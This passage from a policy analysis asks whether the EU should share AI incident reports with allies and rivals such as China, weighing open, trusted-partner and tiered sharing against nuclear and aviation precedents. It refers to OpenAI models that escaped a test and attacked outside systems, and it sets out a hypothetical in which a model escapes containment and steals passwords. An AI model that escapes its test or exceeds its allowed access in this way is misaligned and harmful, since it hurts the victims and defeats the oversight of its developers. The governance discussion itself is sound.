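Ursula von der Leyen signed the statement as President of the Commission, along with leaders or ministers from 20 countries. Eight of these are EU members, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The statement remained open for others to join.

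"Shared reporting" could mean at least two things. Governments could agree on one form and one set of definitions while each keeps its own reports, or they could pass the reports to one another. The EU could agree to a common form and definitions immediately, but it would need confidentiality arrangements with every recipient before passing on reports. A political statement signed by von der Leyen does not create those arrangements.

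### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris, with many leaders and company heads joining by video. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the French presidency's version of the resulting text. The Dutch version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

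Three EU member states are on the list, but the EU itself is not. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

The declaration covers incidents in more detail than the September statement. Its signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems essential. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. The shared information would include "material precursor signals of serious harm", which covers some of the near misses that EU law leaves out. It could pass between governments, between companies, or between governments and companies.

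The signatories are far more cautious about how this would work in practice. They recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration sets no deadline and names no body to receive the reports. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, but this commitment covers tests, not incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

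France, Finland and the Netherlands are still bound by Article 78, so the declaration alone would not let their authorities put a confidential report into a Paris mechanism. Article 78(5) does allow sharing under multilateral arrangements, so if the signatories created a mechanism, they could write adequate confidentiality rules into it. They would also have to keep companies out of the part that handles regulators' reports, because the EU may share these only with regulatory authorities.

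### US resistance and Canada's proposed board

The Commission wants wider rules than either statement contains. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to recur. António Costa, President of the European Council, told the UN General Assembly in September that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global standards (*EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

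The Trump administration opposes this. At a G20 innovation summit in early September, it urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Virkkunen replied that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). He has also called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

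US resistance is a serious obstacle to sharing incident data, since the companies in the summer's incidents are American. The US government could still accept a confidentiality arrangement between the AI Office and a US regulator without changing its stated position, because the arrangement would set no global rules and create no new institution. There is no public sign that either side has proposed one.

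Virkkunen expects the reluctant countries to reconsider regulation fairly soon, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an October interview. The Commission also hopes that November's midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, will make an agreement more likely. Von der Leyen sees Congress as a possible partner for talks on global rules, though she expects the talks to take time, according to Uuk. Congress could pass reporting laws or press the administration, but it does not conduct foreign policy, so the election may change less than the Commission hopes. Britain may offer an earlier opportunity, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027.

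Canada has proposed a permanent body, and Prime Minister Mark Carney has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators but has no binding powers. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

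In November the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders about enforcement also asked them to back the Canadian board. The Commission supports the Norwegian and Finnish initiative for an international monitoring body but has not publicly endorsed Canada's version. On 3 December Solomon said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada has not said publicly whether the board would receive incident reports. If it did, the EU could share confidential reports with it only if the recipients counted as regulatory authorities of third countries, and an international secretariat might not.

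## Should the EU share incident reports with China and other rivals?

Article 78 sets the same conditions for sharing confidential information with Chinese regulators as with Japanese ones. The decision to seek a confidentiality arrangement with a non-allied state (a third country that the EU treats as a rival or does not trust with sensitive information) is therefore political. China is the hardest case because it is a rival whose companies build some of the world's most capable models.

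Many people have argued about cooperating with China on AI safety in general, but nobody seems to have made a detailed public case for or against sharing the EU's incident reports. The three answers below are inferences from those general arguments.

### Share with everyone

A model that can hack a company in Germany can hack one in China. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's model may exist in another's. If a Chinese developer learns of the fault early, it can fix its own model before that model harms anyone in Europe. On this view, the EU gains from warning a rival even if the rival shares nothing in return.

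Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese business representative on the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, came close to this position at a meeting in Hangzhou in September 2026. He said that AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone, according to China.org.cn's *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese state and had reason to highlight such remarks. A UN advisory group on AI had already gone further in 2023, calling for a global incident reporting system, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Neither De Mello nor the UN group discussed reports held by the EU.

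### Share only with trusted partners

An incident report may help an attacker repeat a failure, and may also reveal what a company's unreleased models can do and how well the company guards them. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese regulator could hardly guarantee that the security services would not see a report.

China's handling of software flaws is some evidence for this worry. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), which Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso wrote for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that these reports reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security.

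Sharing incident reports with China would probably also lead the United States to cooperate less with the EU. Many of the AI Office's most sensitive reports will come from American companies, so sharing them would reveal those companies' secrets to the US government's main rival.

The nearest official example of this approach is a November agreement among the United States and eight partners to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports the agreement, citing the Financial Times. The agreement is not about incident reports, but a government that sees China as a risk to its AI technology would probably not want to send them there.

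### Share in tiers

Some facts in an incident report are much more sensitive than others, so the EU could send urgent warnings and anonymised lessons to everyone, and full reports only to a few regulators. Cybersecurity teams already work this way with the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels information from red (for named recipients only) to clear (for the public). The Paris Declaration similarly combines rapid alerts with the publication of non-sensitive findings. Nobody seems to have proposed a tiered system for the AI Office's reports.

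Supporters of wide sharing could object that cautious officials will put nearly everything in the strictest tier and publish lessons too vague to use. Those who would share only with trusted partners could object that anonymity won't work because there are so few providers. Both objections are serious, but how serious depends on what the reports contain.

### How much a report gives away

In the Hugging Face case, the public learned within a week that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, which models they were, and whom they had attacked. Chinese officials could read all of this too. A report under the Code would mainly add the root cause analysis, which is the most useful and most sensitive part.

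Some sensitive details in a root cause analysis become safer to share over time. A flaw in ordinary software loses most of its danger once users have installed the patch, so a delay of a few weeks may be enough. Weaknesses in a model can last much longer, because developers have no simple patch for a model that exceeds its limits to finish a task, and other companies' models may behave the same way. The findings a Chinese developer most needs may therefore also stay dangerous to share the longest.

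An exchange can also reveal things about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argue AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for talking, but Beijing presumably learns just as much in return. The argument supports sharing incident reports only if China has comparable reports to offer.

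### What China could offer in return

China has had reporting duties for longer than the EU, but they cover different things. Wei and Heim explain that under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, providers must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about "illegal content". In China that includes political speech that European law protects, so many of these reports would be useless to the AI Office. The rules cover services offered to the Chinese public, not internal research. If a model escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory, the laboratory might therefore not have to report it under these rules. Article 2(8) may create a similar exemption in Europe.

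Another set of Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, is closer to what the EU would want. Network operators must report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they affect critical infrastructure. The EU's shortest deadline for AI incidents is two days. But the Chinese duty falls on the operator whose network suffers the incident. If a Chinese company's model broke into a firm in France, it is not clear that the company would have to tell anyone. So even if China were willing to reciprocate, it might have no root cause analysis to send.

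China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance supports "threat information sharing" and emergency response mechanisms, though Wei and Heim find it uncertain how China will put this into practice.

### The US channel and the missing European one

The best evidence on China's willingness to share incident data comes from its talks with the United States. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

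When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their statements side by side. The two are almost identical, except that the American statement calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and neither statement defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

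Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting produced little. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Chinese account mentions neither the incident channel nor the next round of the AI dialogue, which was due that month.

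Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Trump's government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

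There is no public sign that the US or China has used the channel yet, so it offers little evidence of whether China would reciprocate. But the agreement does show that rivals can commit to exchanging warnings without trusting each other or accepting common rules. The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI, yet it has gone further than the EU in arranging to exchange warnings with Beijing.

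The EU and China have no comparable channel. Xinhua's *China, EU agree to keep bilateral trade ties stable* (2026) reports that their trade talks in Beijing in October produced 16 points of agreement on subjects such as export controls and intellectual property. There is no public sign that they discussed AI incidents. The meeting in Hangzhou was between advisory bodies, which cannot make commitments for either side.

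Jens Eskelund, who has led the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, wants common AI standards so that companies do not face two separate systems. His article, Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), does not propose sharing incident reports. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November and plan to return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). That would be a natural time to decide whether to ask Beijing for a channel for sharing incident reports.

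### How rivals share nuclear and aviation accidents

Rival states have exchanged accident information for decades. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later the Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to warn others when a radioactive release may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The warning covers the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and the data needed to protect people. Warnings about accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary.

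Countries share more detailed lessons through separate systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs reporting systems for nuclear power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. The one for power plants is open only to participating countries, which include China, Russia and the United States. This counts against the trusted-partner view, since the closed group includes rivals with a common interest in preventing accidents.

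International aviation rules give the countries involved in a crash access to the investigation. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it, and these may send representatives to the investigation. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators took part despite poor relations between the two governments. The rules also call for a public final report, within a year if possible, but China had not published one by the third anniversary of the crash.

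Compliance is patchy in the nuclear field too. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility. AI incidents leave no similar trace for other countries to measure, and OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months. A state that hid an AI incident would therefore be less likely to be found out than one that hid a nuclear accident, so the EU should expect less from a Chinese promise to report AI incidents than from a promise to report nuclear ones.

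Another difference is that a root cause analysis of an AI model might help attackers and competitors, whereas a report on a plane crash rarely helps anyone crash another plane or overtake its manufacturer. The precedents therefore strongly support warning rivals and giving affected countries a role, but provide weaker support for sending them everything.

### Whether companies would still report

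Providers must by law report serious incidents, but in doubtful cases they are the first to judge whether an incident is serious. A company that expected its reports to reach Beijing might therefore interpret the definition narrowly and write less in the reports it did file.

Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with fines. Regulators want reports both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible, but fear of punishment can make people report less openly, which makes learning harder. Few systems in the safety-critical industries they studied pursue both aims. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that the agency's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. AI companies would probably report less freely, because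 their reports could reveal trade secrets, while a pilot's report of a bird strike does not.

The EU could copy the separation by keeping Article 55 for serious incidents and adding a voluntary scheme for near misses, with a promise that only anonymised lessons would leave the AI Office. Companies would then have less to fear from wide sharing, and other countries would learn about failures the Act doesn't cover.

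Sharing warnings and general lessons should do little harm to incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own incidents, and both signed the Paris Declaration, which includes a commitment to early warning. But no company has publicly agreed to let the EU pass full reports to China, and it is hard to see why one would.

### Sorting one report

Tiers help only if officials can separate the useful parts of a report from the dangerous ones. Suppose a European company is testing a model's hacking skills. The model finds an unknown flaw in a popular file-transfer program, uses it to escape from the test and breaks into a hosting company in Brazil, where it copies customers' passwords. Brazil is an affected state because the victim is there. China is also affected because many organisations there run the same flawed program.

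| Part of the report | For the public | For any affected state | Only under a confidentiality arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The quarter in which it happened | Exact times, so that companies can search their logs | When the provider noticed, and how it responded hour by hour |
| Harm | Passwords stolen from one company | Which organisations in that state to alert | The victim's losses and customer data |
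| Chain of events | A model left a test and entered an outside system | The internet addresses that the attack came from, and the program it exploited | The full log of the model's actions |
| Root cause | The test environment had an unintended route to the internet | Whether the same weakness threatens other systems | The model's inputs and outputs, and the safeguards that failed |
| Fixes | General advice on isolating tests | The patch, or a way to block the attack until there is one | The provider's new defences and their remaining gaps |

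The middle column is the hardest to apply. If the EU names the program before a patch exists, it tells every recipient where to look for an unknown flaw, which Chinese agencies may want to exploit. The provider should therefore tell the program's maker first. Until the patch is ready, affected states would get only the network addresses used in the attack and instructions for blocking it. This delays part of the warning, but China would still get enough to protect its networks.

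Article 78 has no exception for affected states, so the AI Office could not simply copy this column from the provider's report and send it abroad. There may be another route for cyberattacks, because the NIS2 Directive allows national computer emergency teams in the EU to cooperate with their counterparts outside it. If a European organisation had also suffered the attack and reported it to its national team, that team could warn the Chinese one without using the provider's report. Sharing information about an incident that involved no cyberattack, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice, would require a different legal power.

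Sorted this way, the report gives China a usable warning and very little help in repeating the attack. Tiers are therefore the best of the three answers, although the trusted-partner view is right about the last column as long as China cannot credibly keep a report from its security services. The AI Office should also set a date for reviewing each restriction, because officials otherwise have little reason to lift it. In this example, the name of the program could become public soon after the patch, and the exact times once the investigation ends. The inputs that triggered the incident should stay restricted until the company can show that they no longer work on its own models or anyone else's.
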